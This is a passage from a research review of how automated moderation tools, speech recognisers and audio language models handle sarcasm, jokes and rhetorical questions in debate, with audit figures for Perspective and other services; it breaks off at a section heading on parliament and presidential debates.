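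"Harmless" here means only that a sentence is not hate speech. "You make me sick" counts as non-hateful because it attacks an individual, although a debate moderator might reasonably flag it.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out humour. They had interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate, and concluded that whether a joke is hateful depends on contested moral judgements; one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". They included only cases with an answer that nearly everyone accepts, which made the test reliable but excluded jokes. The only questions in the test are hateful ones, such as one asking why all members of a group are repulsive. Perspective caught 99.3 percent of these, but the test has no harmless rhetorical questions, so a model's score would not drop if it flagged every sharp question.

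### An audit of commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five moderation services that companies sell or give away, sending them about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four existing collections, each half hateful and half not. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements, many of them hateful only by implication. Civil Comments has longer comments written by people, HateXplain has short and explicit ones, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. These are the shares of legitimate texts that each service flagged:

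| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

Perspective's false positive rate ranged from 1.2 to 42.3 percent depending on the collection, so a single advertised rate is a poor guide to how a service will treat comments on a particular platform. A low rate can also mean that the software flags very little. Perspective's 1.2 percent rate was on ToxiGen, where it missed 75.4 percent of the hateful statements.

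The researchers then read a sample of the errors, including 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and sorted them by cause. The main causes were neutral or factual sentences that mention a group, slurs in harmless uses, and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech). The researchers took their categories from earlier work on classifier failures, and none covered jokes, sarcasm or rhetorical questions. A misread joke therefore had to go under another heading or under "unsure", which made up between 9 and 17 percent of the false positives, depending on the service. The researchers do mention sarcasm and humour as ways of expressing hatred without slurs. Implied hate made up between 19 and 28 percent of the misses they coded.

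Another test compared the scores of sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Sentences that named a minority generally scored higher than those that named the majority group, and the effect was strongest and most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people. A joke about the speaker's own minority identity can therefore score higher simply because it names the group.

InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found a related pattern on real accounts when it compared Perspective's scores for tweets from drag queens and from far-right accounts. Mock insults are a familiar part of drag culture, so these tweets are a good place to look for misread banter. Hartmann and colleagues cite the study, published by Dias Oliva and others in 2021, as showing that Perspective systematically over-moderates LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech. The comparison shows how the software treats a group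 of speakers, and banter is only one likely reason for the result, alongside reclaimed slurs and plain mentions of being gay.

### Rhetorical questions in forecasting errors

Among these tests, only two studies of Reddit give percentages for rhetorical questions and sarcasm. In both, a model received a hateful comment and a reply to it, and had to predict how uncivil the conversation would become after the reply.

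Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, collected 34,115 such replies and scored what followed each one:

S = 0.8 × U − 0.2 × C

U is the sum, over all users in the later conversation, of the square root of the number of uncivil comments each one posted. C is the same sum for civil comments. The square root makes ten rude people count for more than one person who is rude ten times. The top quarter of scores counted as high incivility, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as medium. A single uncivil comment gives S = 0.8, which counted as high, and a reply that nobody answered scores 0, which counted as medium. Classifiers, not people, labelled the later comments as uncivil, but the scores matched human judgement in 94.3 percent of 194 test pairs.

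The best model chose the right level 55 percent of the time. The researchers read 200 of its errors and found rhetorical questions in 23 percent and sarcasm or irony in 15 percent. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, repeated the analysis with a revised incivility score and 100 errors, and found rhetorical questions in 26 percent and sarcasm or irony in 18 percent. With samples this small, chance alone could produce these differences. The two studies are also not independent, because both drew their replies from the same 1.4 million Reddit posts.

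These are shares of errors. To turn one into an error rate, one also has to know how common rhetorical questions are among all replies:

error rate on rhetorical questions = overall error rate × (their share of the errors ÷ their share of all replies)

The researchers in the first study counted rhetorical questions only among the model's errors, so the figures do not show whether these replies were harder for the model than others, equally hard or easier. The model was wrong about 45 percent of all replies. If 23 percent of all replies contained a rhetorical question, its error rate on them was also about 45 percent. If the share was 15 percent, the error rate was about 69 percent, and if it was 40 percent, about 26 percent.

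The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low would lead a moderator to ignore a remark. The two papers print four examples of errors involving rhetorical questions or sarcasm, and in three of them the forecast was too low. In one, a person had defended calling others names, and someone replied, "Maybe go look in a mirror?" The model predicted low incivility, but high incivility followed. It made the same mistake with "I'd make a rebuttal but I hate getting into fights with children."

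In the fourth example, the model predicted high incivility after the reply "Are you an idiot? Can you read?", but the correct label was "medium" because nobody answered. Most people would call the reply an insult, and a moderator would have been right to flag it.

Forecasting research shows why software might learn to treat questions as a sign of hostility. Zhang and colleagues matched 635 Wikipedia conversations that ended in a personal attack with 635 from the same discussion pages that stayed civil. Those that ended in an attack were significantly more likely to open with a direct question or with a sentence beginning with "you". In the first Reddit study, replies with more question marks tended to precede more uncivil conversations. A model trained on such data could learn to count "Do you think hospitals run on good wishes?" against the speaker. The signal is weak, however. Given the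 opening exchanges of two conversations, a model using politeness, directness and the type of opening remark picked the one that would end in an attack 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 72 percent for people.

### Whether the previous comment helps

If listeners need the previous turn to understand a rhetorical question, software should do better when it has that turn. The two Reddit studies tested this for forecasting. They trained the same model, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is small by current standards, once with the reply alone and once with the hateful comment as well. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

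F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The scores below are averages over the three incivility levels, weighted by how common each level is.

| Model and input | *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* | *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reply only | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, hateful comment and reply | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Best RoBERTa version, reply only | 0.49 | 0.50 |
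| Best RoBERTa version, hateful comment and reply | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Including the previous comment added two points in the plain versions, and neither gain was statistically significant. The "best" versions had extra training on related material. In the first study the researchers tried five kinds of material, including a collection of sarcastic remarks. Material labelled by whether a reply agrees with or attacks the comment before it gave the best results, which suggests the model gained more from learning how two comments relate than from learning to spot sarcasm.

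This is a weak test of the theory. The model was given only one earlier comment, and the researchers note that the full conversation might have helped more. A forecast's accuracy also depends on who reads the reply and their mood, which no amount of earlier text reveals. The results cover all replies together, so an improvement on rhetorical questions might not be visible among thousands of other cases. Still, rhetorical questions were the most common type of error in both studies, even though the best model was given the previous comment.

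People's judgements depend on context as well. Zhang and colleagues showed their annotators whole conversations when asking about personal attacks, because whether a comment is antisocial often depends on what came before. They also asked who the target was, to make sure that annotators read the earlier turns. When the task was to find any toxic comment, annotators in a trial run found whole conversations tiring, so the researchers cut the conversations into snippets of three comments. Kumar and colleagues showed comments without context, because they wanted to judge classifiers under the conditions in which sites used them. Ratings made without context show whether software judges a remark as a stranger would, but only ratings made with context can show that the stranger was wrong.

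### Language models and older results

All the software in these tests dates from 2024 or earlier, so the figures apply to older systems. Most of those systems were classifiers that scored one text at a time, without the agenda and earlier turns that an operator can give a general language model.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did worse on the forecasting test in the second Reddit study than the much smaller RoBERTa, with a best F1 of 0.42 against 0.51. About 23.5 percent of replies led to high incivility. Given only the reply and no labelled examples, GPT-4o found 59 percent of these, but only 30 percent of its "high" predictions were right. These figures imply that it predicted high incivility for about 46 percent of all replies, roughly twice the true share, and for about 42 percent of the replies that did not lead to it. Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions lowered this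 false positive rate to about 22 percent, close to the best RoBERTa model's 20 percent.

So GPT-4o labelled too many replies "high" until it was given examples of the researchers' labels. It had little way to infer the cutoff without them, because "high" meant the top quarter of scores in one particular collection. RoBERTa had learned the cutoff from more than 26,000 training examples. Including the hateful comment did not help GPT-4o either. With examples, its F1 was 0.42 from the reply alone and 0.40 from the comment and reply together. These results don't measure how well GPT-4o understood sarcasm, and several generations of stronger models have followed it.

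Hartmann and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on Perspective, compare the tools that operators might use instead. Detoxify, a free classifier, was trained on comment collections that Jigsaw published, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which operators can download and run, take a written policy as input, so an operator could tell them to permit banter. Whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as toxic, and operators seldom keep careful records of the wording they used. The paper assesses the design of these tools and does not test them.

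A useful test of a current model for live debate would report its false positive rate separately for jokes, sarcastic replies and rhetorical questions. It would include the surrounding conversation and use labels from people who understood the exchange. An overall accuracy figure can't replace these separate rates, because if one legitimate remark in twenty is sarcastic, a system that flagged every sarcastic remark and nothing else would have a false positive rate of only 5 percent.

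### What ends with Perspective

When Jigsaw switches Perspective off on December 31, 2026, researchers will no longer be able to repeat measurements that used it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or examine the service. Of these, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to grade the output of language models, and 29 to filter the text used to train such models.

Measurements of Perspective were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without letting users choose a fixed version or publishing a full list of changes. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the texts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective. According to the 2026 paper, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which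 cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The result of 48.2 percent on HateCheck's harmless sentences therefore describes Perspective in December 2020, and the version that operators used in 2024 may have done better or worse.

How much Perspective's closure affects a study depends on where the study's correct answers came from. Kumar and colleagues published their participants' ratings, and HateCheck's sentences and labels are also public, so anyone can test new software on both. The Wikipedia conversations that Zhang and colleagues collected also have human labels, although nobody will be able to rerun the search that selected them. The closure affects studies more if they used Perspective's score itself as the measure of toxicity. If a reader suspects that some of the "toxic" comments in such a study were jokes, the reader cannot check this from the scores, and will no longer be able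 to run similar comments through Perspective.

Some of Perspective's biases may outlast it because developers used it to clean training text for language models. They removed whatever it scored as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that this took out a disproportionate amount of African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. It probably also removed friendly insults, since they resemble real ones. A language model trained on the remaining text would have seen fewer examples of the banter that a moderator needs to recognise, though how much this affects current models is an open question.

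Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public collections, to preserve them for later comparison. The archive contains each text's scores and record number but not the text itself, partly to avoid spreading abusive material. Anyone searching it for misread jokes will have to fetch the original comments from each collection, and some from social media platforms may no longer be available.

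## Experiments with speech: transcripts and tone of voice

Automated moderation of live debate usually requires turning speech into text, a step that tests on written comments leave out. Experiments with recorded speech show how transcription changes a remark, and whether a model that receives the audio directly is better at recognising jokes and sarcasm.

### What a transcript leaves out

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) counted 1,341 errors in a set of automatic transcripts, equal to about 10 percent of the text. In 59 percent of the errors the software wrote a different word from the one spoken, and in about 37 percent it left something out. Function words, which include "if" and "not", made up more than half of the omissions. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "I'm not calling you a liar", the transcript contains an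 accusation the speaker took care to avoid.

About a fifth of the omissions were hesitations and discourse markers, such as "um" and "well". These words carry little information, but they soften a remark. For example, "Well, I mean, you would say that" is milder than "You would say that". In one case the software skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, which would be a quarter of a 45-second turn. Readers may not notice such errors, because the software often produced a grammatical sentence rather than an exact record of the sounds.

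Besides tone and laughter, a transcript can lose the difference between a question and a statement, because the software has to infer the question marks. If the debater had asked "You think hospitals run on good wishes?", only the rising pitch would have marked it as a question. If the software put a full stop there instead, the sentence would read as an accusation that the opponent believed something silly.

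### Offences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition can also put an offensive word into a harmless remark. For *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected Amazon's and Google's automatic transcripts of about 7,000 videos from popular children's channels. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of 16 highly offensive words in a transcript. Two annotators listened to 100 passages transcribed with such words, and nobody had said the offensive word in any of them. The software had turned "crab" into "crap", "brave" into "rape" and "duck" into an obscenity. It could make the same mistake when a debater says "You can't duck this question".

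The choice of service made a large difference. For one channel, the researchers counted 383 highly offensive words in Amazon's transcripts and 9 in Google's. Ignoring words with low confidence scores doesn't solve the problem, because Amazon's service gave high scores to many of the obscene words. Ramesh and colleagues also tried hiding each offensive word and asking a language model to choose a similar word that fitted the sentence. The best model restored the right word in 25 percent of Amazon's errors and 28 percent of Google's. Current language models would probably do better, particularly if they also had the agenda. The one-in-ten figure doesn't carry over to debates, because children's videos are hard to transcribe, with songs, background music and very young speakers.

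Some speech recognisers write whole sentences that have no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this error in Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI. They ran 13,140 short interview clips through it twice in spring 2023 and checked by hand the passages that differed between the two runs. Whisper invented text for about 1.4 percent of the clips. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had a "terror knife" and had killed a number of people.

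Of the transcripts with invented text, 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups. That is roughly one in 400 of all transcripts, and the method misses any invented text that was the same both times. When the researchers retested the 187 faulty clips in December 2023, only 12 still failed. Services from five other companies produced no invented text on those clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other services.

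Newer tests show that recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25 to 29 percent of recordings of noise. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult audio on which people marked the errors, the share of utterances with invented text ranged from 21.4 to 43.8 percent, depending on the recogniser.

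Whisper itself also still produces text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9 percent of clips of an empty room and 89.9 percent of clips of other sounds without speech. In an earlier experiment, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of the recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rates depend on the sounds chosen and on whether a stray full stop counts as text.

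Zolkepli explains the cause. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio gives it little guidance, it produces fluent text anyway, because its training consisted of producing fluent text. The standard measure of accuracy does not reveal this:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when nobody is speaking. A speech recogniser can therefore have a low published word error rate and still produce sentences during silence.

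For a debate, failure rates on real conversation matter more than those on empty rooms. Zolkepli searched recordings for two obvious signs of failure, long runs of repetition and words written where a separate program detected no voice. They appeared in 2.94 percent of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and in 0.05 percent of clips from parliaments. A debate in which software opens one microphone at a time is probably closer to the parliamentary recordings, and an open video call is probably closer to the meetings. The parliamentary figure may be too low, since collections of speech often leave out the silent stretches where most failures occur.

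Most of the phrases Whisper invents are stock ones, such as "thank you for watching", which it probably learned from video subtitles. They are unlikely to raise a toxicity score, but they could lower a relevance score, and a moderator might then warn a silent participant for going off topic. Suppressing these phrases can also make Whisper miss real speech. One version, trained on sounds without speech, wrote words for only 9.3 percent of clips without speech, but it also recovered only 41.1 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. It might miss a quick "just kidding" after a pause.

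### Pauses, accents and people talking at once

Transcription errors affect some speakers more than others. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews that included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. On average, these speakers' clips contained no voice for 41 percent of their length, against 15 percent for people without aphasia, and Whisper invented text in more of them (1.7 percent of clips against 1.2 percent). Across all speakers, Whisper invented text more often in clips with a larger share of silence. Koenecke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that very old people and people speaking a second language may face the same risk because they hesitate more. Ramesh and colleagues name second-language speakers as one source of the obscene errors.

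Transcription errors also affect how people judge a speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people in the United States a talk by speakers with various accents, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered ratings of both the speaker and the content. The drop was similar for all accents, so the harm falls mostly on speakers whose accents the software transcribes badly. If a platform shows live captions and then asks participants to vote on a flag, caption errors may have turned some voters against the speaker.

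When speakers overlap, the system must also work out who said what. Suppose one debater says "My own figure was idiotic" while another says "Your budget". If the recogniser merges the two into "Your budget was idiotic", it attributes to one of them an insult that neither made. The failure rate on meeting recordings gives some idea of how hard this is, but it does not separate errors caused by overlap from those caused by distance and noise.

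Better transcripts would still leave many false flags in place. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) had people correct the automatic transcripts, then reran the same text classifiers on them. Overall accuracy improved, but the false positive rate on remarks that mention social groups barely changed, so the classifiers were the main cause of those errors. They are probably also the main cause of false flags on banter.

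### Whether the sound of the voice helps

People use tone of voice to recognise sarcasm. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of the research, reports that linguists have confirmed that prosody matters across languages. An audio language model, which takes in sound directly and answers in text, should therefore have an advantage over a model that reads only a transcript.

Early results were poor. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models detect sarcasm, scoring them by the average of the F1 for each answer. Random guessing scored 50, GPT-4o scored 53.6, and a system that transcribed the speech and passed it to a text model scored 32.8. Every system scored below 50 on detecting humour. All of these models are now old, and three studies from 2026 look more closely at how newer ones handle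 voice.

#### Words against prosody

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, asked Qwen3-Omni, an audio language model from Alibaba, whether the speaker was sarcastic in 690 English clips from the MUStARD collection, mostly from sitcoms, and 3,960 clips of Mandarin conversation. They tested four versions of each clip: the original, one with the words intact but the pitch flattened and the loudness evened out, one with the pitch and timing intact but the words hard to understand, and one with both the words and the tone of voice removed.

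They measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take one sarcastic clip and one sincere clip at random:

AUROC = probability that the sarcastic clip gets the higher score (counting a tie as half)

An AUROC of 1 means the model always ranks the pair correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model can have a good AUROC and still make bad decisions if the operator sets the threshold badly.

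| Version of the clip | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Words kept, pitch and loudness flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Pitch and timing kept, words obscured | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| Both removed | 0.343 | 0.471 |

Part of the gap came from clip length. Sarcastic English clips averaged 5.77 seconds and sincere ones 4.45, and the model tended to give long unintelligible clips low scores. After the researchers corrected for length, AUROC was still higher when the clips kept their words than when they kept their prosody, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin. This means the model would correctly order roughly 14 more of every hundred pairs of one sarcastic and one sincere clip.

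The original voice helped, since flattening it lowered performance by 0.106 in English and 0.046 in Mandarin. Some of that loss may come from damage to the words, because the processing also made the speech harder to transcribe. Prosody alone raised the sarcasm score of most clips compared with the version that had neither words nor prosody, but the model still answered "not sarcastic" every time.

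Sun and colleagues also gave the model the preceding lines of dialogue. With the original recording, this raised AUROC from 0.734 to 0.774 in Mandarin but only from 0.775 to 0.780 in English. As in the Reddit studies, the added context helped less than theory would suggest.

#### Lively voices and false alarms

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, compared five kinds of input: the transcript, the recording and the prosody, each on its own, and the transcript combined with either the recording or the prosody. To isolate the prosody, they filtered out the higher frequencies, which leaves a murmur like a conversation heard through a wall. They used 1,202 English sitcom clips and 2,705 clips of Mandarin stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic.

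Adding a transcript to the audio made two Qwen models wrongly report sarcasm in a further 1 to 12 percent of all clips, or roughly 2 to 24 percent of the sincere clips, which made up half the total. Adding the audio to a transcript made the larger model raise false alarms on a further 9.8 percent of English clips and 8.6 percent of Mandarin ones. The smaller model hardly changed in English. In the paper's detailed results, the larger model also missed fewer sarcastic clips with audio, by 7.5 and 9.7 percent of the total, although the abstract reports no improvement in detecting real sarcasm. Audio therefore made that model more likely to answer "sarcastic" whether or not the clip was sarcastic.

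The models' written reasoning suggests why they mistook sincere speech for sarcasm. In one false alarm, the model described a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" and took it to contradict the literal words. Chen and colleagues found that the sincere clips that set off false alarms had higher pitch than those that did not, and more pauses or more irregular ones. The models were treating high pitch as a sign of sarcasm, although sarcastic clips in English tended to have lower pitch.

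To check that these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8 percent and lengthened the pauses, without changing the words. The models then classified 34 to 61 percent of the English clips and 19 to 41 percent of the Mandarin clips as sarcastic. The same changes caused Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to misclassify 4.7 to 17.1 percent of clips.

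These results are a concern for people who get nervous or excited in a debate, because either feeling can raise the pitch of the voice and break up its rhythm. Hesitant speakers could also be transcribed wrongly, because long pauses make a speech recogniser more likely to add words that nobody said.

#### From sitcoms to podcasts

Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *ProSarc*, built a sarcasm detector that uses only sound. It compares the overall pitch, loudness and tone of an utterance with how the voice changes from moment to moment, and treats a mismatch as a sign of sarcasm. It reached an F1 of 75.3 on sitcom clips and 62.9 on 1,000 clips of spontaneous podcast speech.

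F1 combines precision with recall, and here it needs a reference point. Half the clips in each set were sarcastic, so a program that called every clip sarcastic would have a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

The detector did worse on podcasts than on sitcoms. It was only slightly better than guessing on podcasts, with 63.6 percent of its verdicts correct. Its accuracy and recall imply that it called about 35 percent of the sincere podcast clips sarcastic. If one remark in twenty were sarcastic, only about one in twelve of its "sarcastic" verdicts would be right. The size of the drop from sitcoms to podcasts is uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (65.6 to 84.9 for sitcoms, 54.1 to 71.6 for podcasts).

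Singh and colleagues also asked people to judge the 50 clips the model was least certain about. Two people who heard only the audio agreed on 68 percent of them. A third, who watched the video, found sarcasm in all 50, including 12 that both listeners had judged sincere. The clues in those 12 were mostly visual, such as pursed lips or a sideways glance. The viewer had to mark where the sarcasm began and ended, which may have encouraged them to find some in every clip. Still, an audio-only moderator on a video call would miss visual clues that the participants can see.

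The researchers suggest sending clips with uncertain verdicts to a person. That could work if the clips on which the model is uncertain are really ambiguous, but the researchers did not ask people to judge the clips on which it was confident, so the comparison between the model and people is incomplete.

### Scoring toxicity from the sound

Some classifiers judge toxicity directly from the recording, without first determining whether the speaker is sarcastic. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained one, ToxiAlert, on 32,561 clips whose labels include seven kinds of toxic speech, one of them "Sarcasm". A clip can count as toxic because of its tone alone, even if the words are harmless. Under this scheme, the hospital question asked in a sarcastic voice would be a violation by definition. A debate moderator would have good reason to reject the scheme, since sarcasm is a normal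 way of arguing and, according to research cited in *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest*, strengthens solidarity in work groups.

Much of the training material is artificial. A language model wrote the sentences for 12,816 clips, and speech software read them aloud in the voices of characters chosen to sound toxic. The classifier may therefore have learned how these artificial characters talk.

Ba and colleagues tested ToxiAlert and several other systems on 2,035 clips from a different collection. They do not print false positive rates for this test, but one can derive them, because balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic clips caught and the share of clean clips passed:

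false positive rate = 1 − (2 × balanced accuracy − share of toxic clips caught)

| System | Toxic clips caught | Clean clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| DeToxy, an earlier audio classifier | 67.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 48.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 9.7% |

The labels in this test depend only on the words, so a polite sentence in a sneering voice counts as clean. ToxiAlert flagged 36.4 percent of the clean clips, and some of those flags may be reasonable because the tone was hostile. The general models flagged far fewer clean clips but missed at least half of the toxic ones. Newer versions may do better on both counts.

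None of ToxiAlert's labels covers banter or laughter, so the results cannot show whether a classifier that receives the laugh in "You daft idiot, that's my argument!" would treat it as a sign of friendship or of mockery. An operator who wants to use audio to distinguish the two would have to test it on friendly insults, with and without the laughter.

### How errors about sarcasm affect speakers

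What an error costs depends on whether the operator treats sarcasm as an excuse or as an offence.

| The software's error | Sarcasm counts as an excuse | Sarcasm counts as an offence |
|---|---|---|
| It misses real sarcasm | A joke in insulting words gets a warning or mute | A sneer in polite words passes |
| It reports sarcasm that isn't there | A sincere insult passes as a joke | A sincere speaker stands accused of mockery |

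The false alarms that Chen and colleagues found would be especially harmful under a rule against mockery. Suppose a nervous debater says "That's a fair point, thank you" in a high voice with an awkward pause. A system that mistook the pitch and pause for sarcasm would flag the concession as mockery, and a reviewer reading the transcript would not see why. Under a rule that excuses sarcasm, the same bias would protect a speaker who shouts a sincere insult in an excited voice.

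Classifying a remark as sarcastic does not establish whether it broke the rules. Operators would do better to treat the classification as a reason for someone to listen to the exchange than as grounds for a sanction.

### Acted clips and real debates

Most of the sarcasm experiments use clips from television comedy. Writers and actors make sarcasm easy for an audience to catch, whereas a debater may deliver it deadpan. Viewers also know the characters. For *ProSarc*, the person who watched the video clips relied partly on particular sitcom characters' habits, which is more like judging a friend than a stranger.

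The clips are also short, averaging 4.6 seconds in the sitcom set that *ProSarc* used. A debate turn can last ten times as long and mix sincere argument with one sarcastic aside, so a single label for the whole turn would be wrong about part of it. Chen and colleagues used software to remove the studio audience's laughter, which would have given the models an extra clue. That made sense for studying the speaker's voice, but in a live discussion the other participants' laughter may be the best evidence that they took a remark as a joke.

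The even split between sarcastic and sincere clips makes models easier to compare, but it can't be used to estimate how often debaters are sarcastic. The podcast clips are closer to ordinary talk, though podcasters also perform for listeners. Chen and colleagues know of no comparable collection of natural interaction that has both recordings and sarcasm labels.

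## Studies of recorded debates and broadcasts

Recordings of news programmes, parliaments, election debates and podcasts are closer than sitcom clips to the arguments a debate moderator has to judge. Sitcom clips test whether software can detect jokes that writers meant an audience to catch. Several research teams have run classifiers on transcripts of debates and broadcasts and compared the results with people's judgements. Most used official or published transcripts, so speech recognition errors had little effect on their findings.

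### Three news programmes

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether Perspective could measure incivility on American television. They used 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. One reader marked the turns in each transcript that stood out as uncivil or civil. The researchers then took 219 excerpts of about 200 words, some around the marked turns and some at random. Two other people rated each excerpt on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The average of these ratings runs from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil), and the two raters typically differed by about one point.

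| Programme | Uncivil turns per show, according to the reader | Turns per show that Perspective scored 0.5 or more | Average rating of excerpts by people (1 to 10) | Average Perspective score of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 4.53 | 6.18 | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *Maddow* | 1.24 | 0.29 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *NewsHour* | 0.29 | 1.41 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People found *NewsHour* the most civil of the three by a clear margin, but Perspective scored it as less civil than *Maddow*. Over the 17 broadcasts, Perspective gave 24 *NewsHour* turns a score of 0.5 or more, while the reader marked 5 as uncivil. At least 19 of the 24 flagged turns (79 percent) were therefore ones the reader had not marked as uncivil. A stricter reader might have agreed with a few more of the flags.

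On *Maddow*, by contrast, sarcasm led Perspective to underestimate incivility. In one excerpt, the speaker mocked the president's idea of Fourth of July fireworks by predicting that he would next claim to have invented rap music and a game that sounds just like baseball. People rated this 7.63 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.10. Another passage, which people rated 7.50 and Perspective scored 0.12, included a rhetorical question in which the speaker asked whether anything in this presidency was settled before the programme *Fox & Friends* said so.

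Grice's account suggests that software will miss sarcastic attacks like these, which use polite words. However, the raters judged tone, and the target was a president who was not in the studio. Under debate rules that permit sarcasm, both excerpts should pass, and Perspective would have passed them without detecting the sarcasm.

Perspective did better on whole excerpts than on single turns. Of the excerpts that people rated civil or borderline, only one scored above 0.5. A sharp phrase counts for less in a 200-word excerpt than in a short turn, which may contain little else. But the two results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers chose many of the excerpts around turns that the reader had marked rather than turns that Perspective had flagged.

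### Words that raised the score

To find out why Perspective overrated ordinary news talk, Hede and colleagues tested 2,671 words from the three programmes one at a time. They put each word into five short sentences, including "They whispered WORD to themselves", "You didn't write WORD" and "Did he say WORD?". None of these sentences is an insult, even with a rude word in it, because the speaker only mentions the word. The researchers judged 65 of the words offensive. For the other 2,606, a score of 0.5 or more on any of the five sentences is plainly a mistake. These are some of the words that caused one:

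| Kind of word | Examples |
|---|---|
| Groups and identities | gay, Muslim, Jew, women, African-Americans, feminism |
| Violence and sex | killed, shooting, murdered, rape, sexual |
| Words with a rude and an innocent meaning | Dick (always a person's name in these programmes), garbage, rats |
| Other | brain, hypocrisy, counter-intelligence |

Jigsaw had already altered Perspective to stop terms for groups such as gay people and Muslims from raising the score, but the change had only partly worked. Any long debate about policing, immigration or religious freedom will use several of these terms, and debaters often accuse each other of hypocrisy.

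Another 325 harmless words scored below 0.5 in all five sentences but averaged more than about 0.11, compared with 0.09 for a sample of common words from low-scoring turns. They include "you", "your", "she", "president", "Republican", "voters" and "lie". Each raises the score only slightly, but several in one sentence may add up, and a rhetorical question aimed at an opponent usually contains "you". The list also includes "LAUGHTER" in capitals, which marks laughter in transcripts and ought to help software recognise a joke. The researchers tested this label only inside their five sentences, so it is unknown how a real laughter note affects the score of the remark beside it.

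These words explain much of the odd ranking. The ones that reached 0.5 appeared in 196 segments of *NewsHour* and 55 of *Maddow*. *NewsHour* also had more segments with offensive words (156 against 101), often because a guest was repeating someone else's insult or describing a bad experience. A teacher at a school where a shooting had happened called arming teachers the "stupidest" thing they had ever heard. Most people would accept that as emphasis. Hede and colleagues advise social scientists not to use Perspective to study incivility in politics.

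### Parliament and presidential debates

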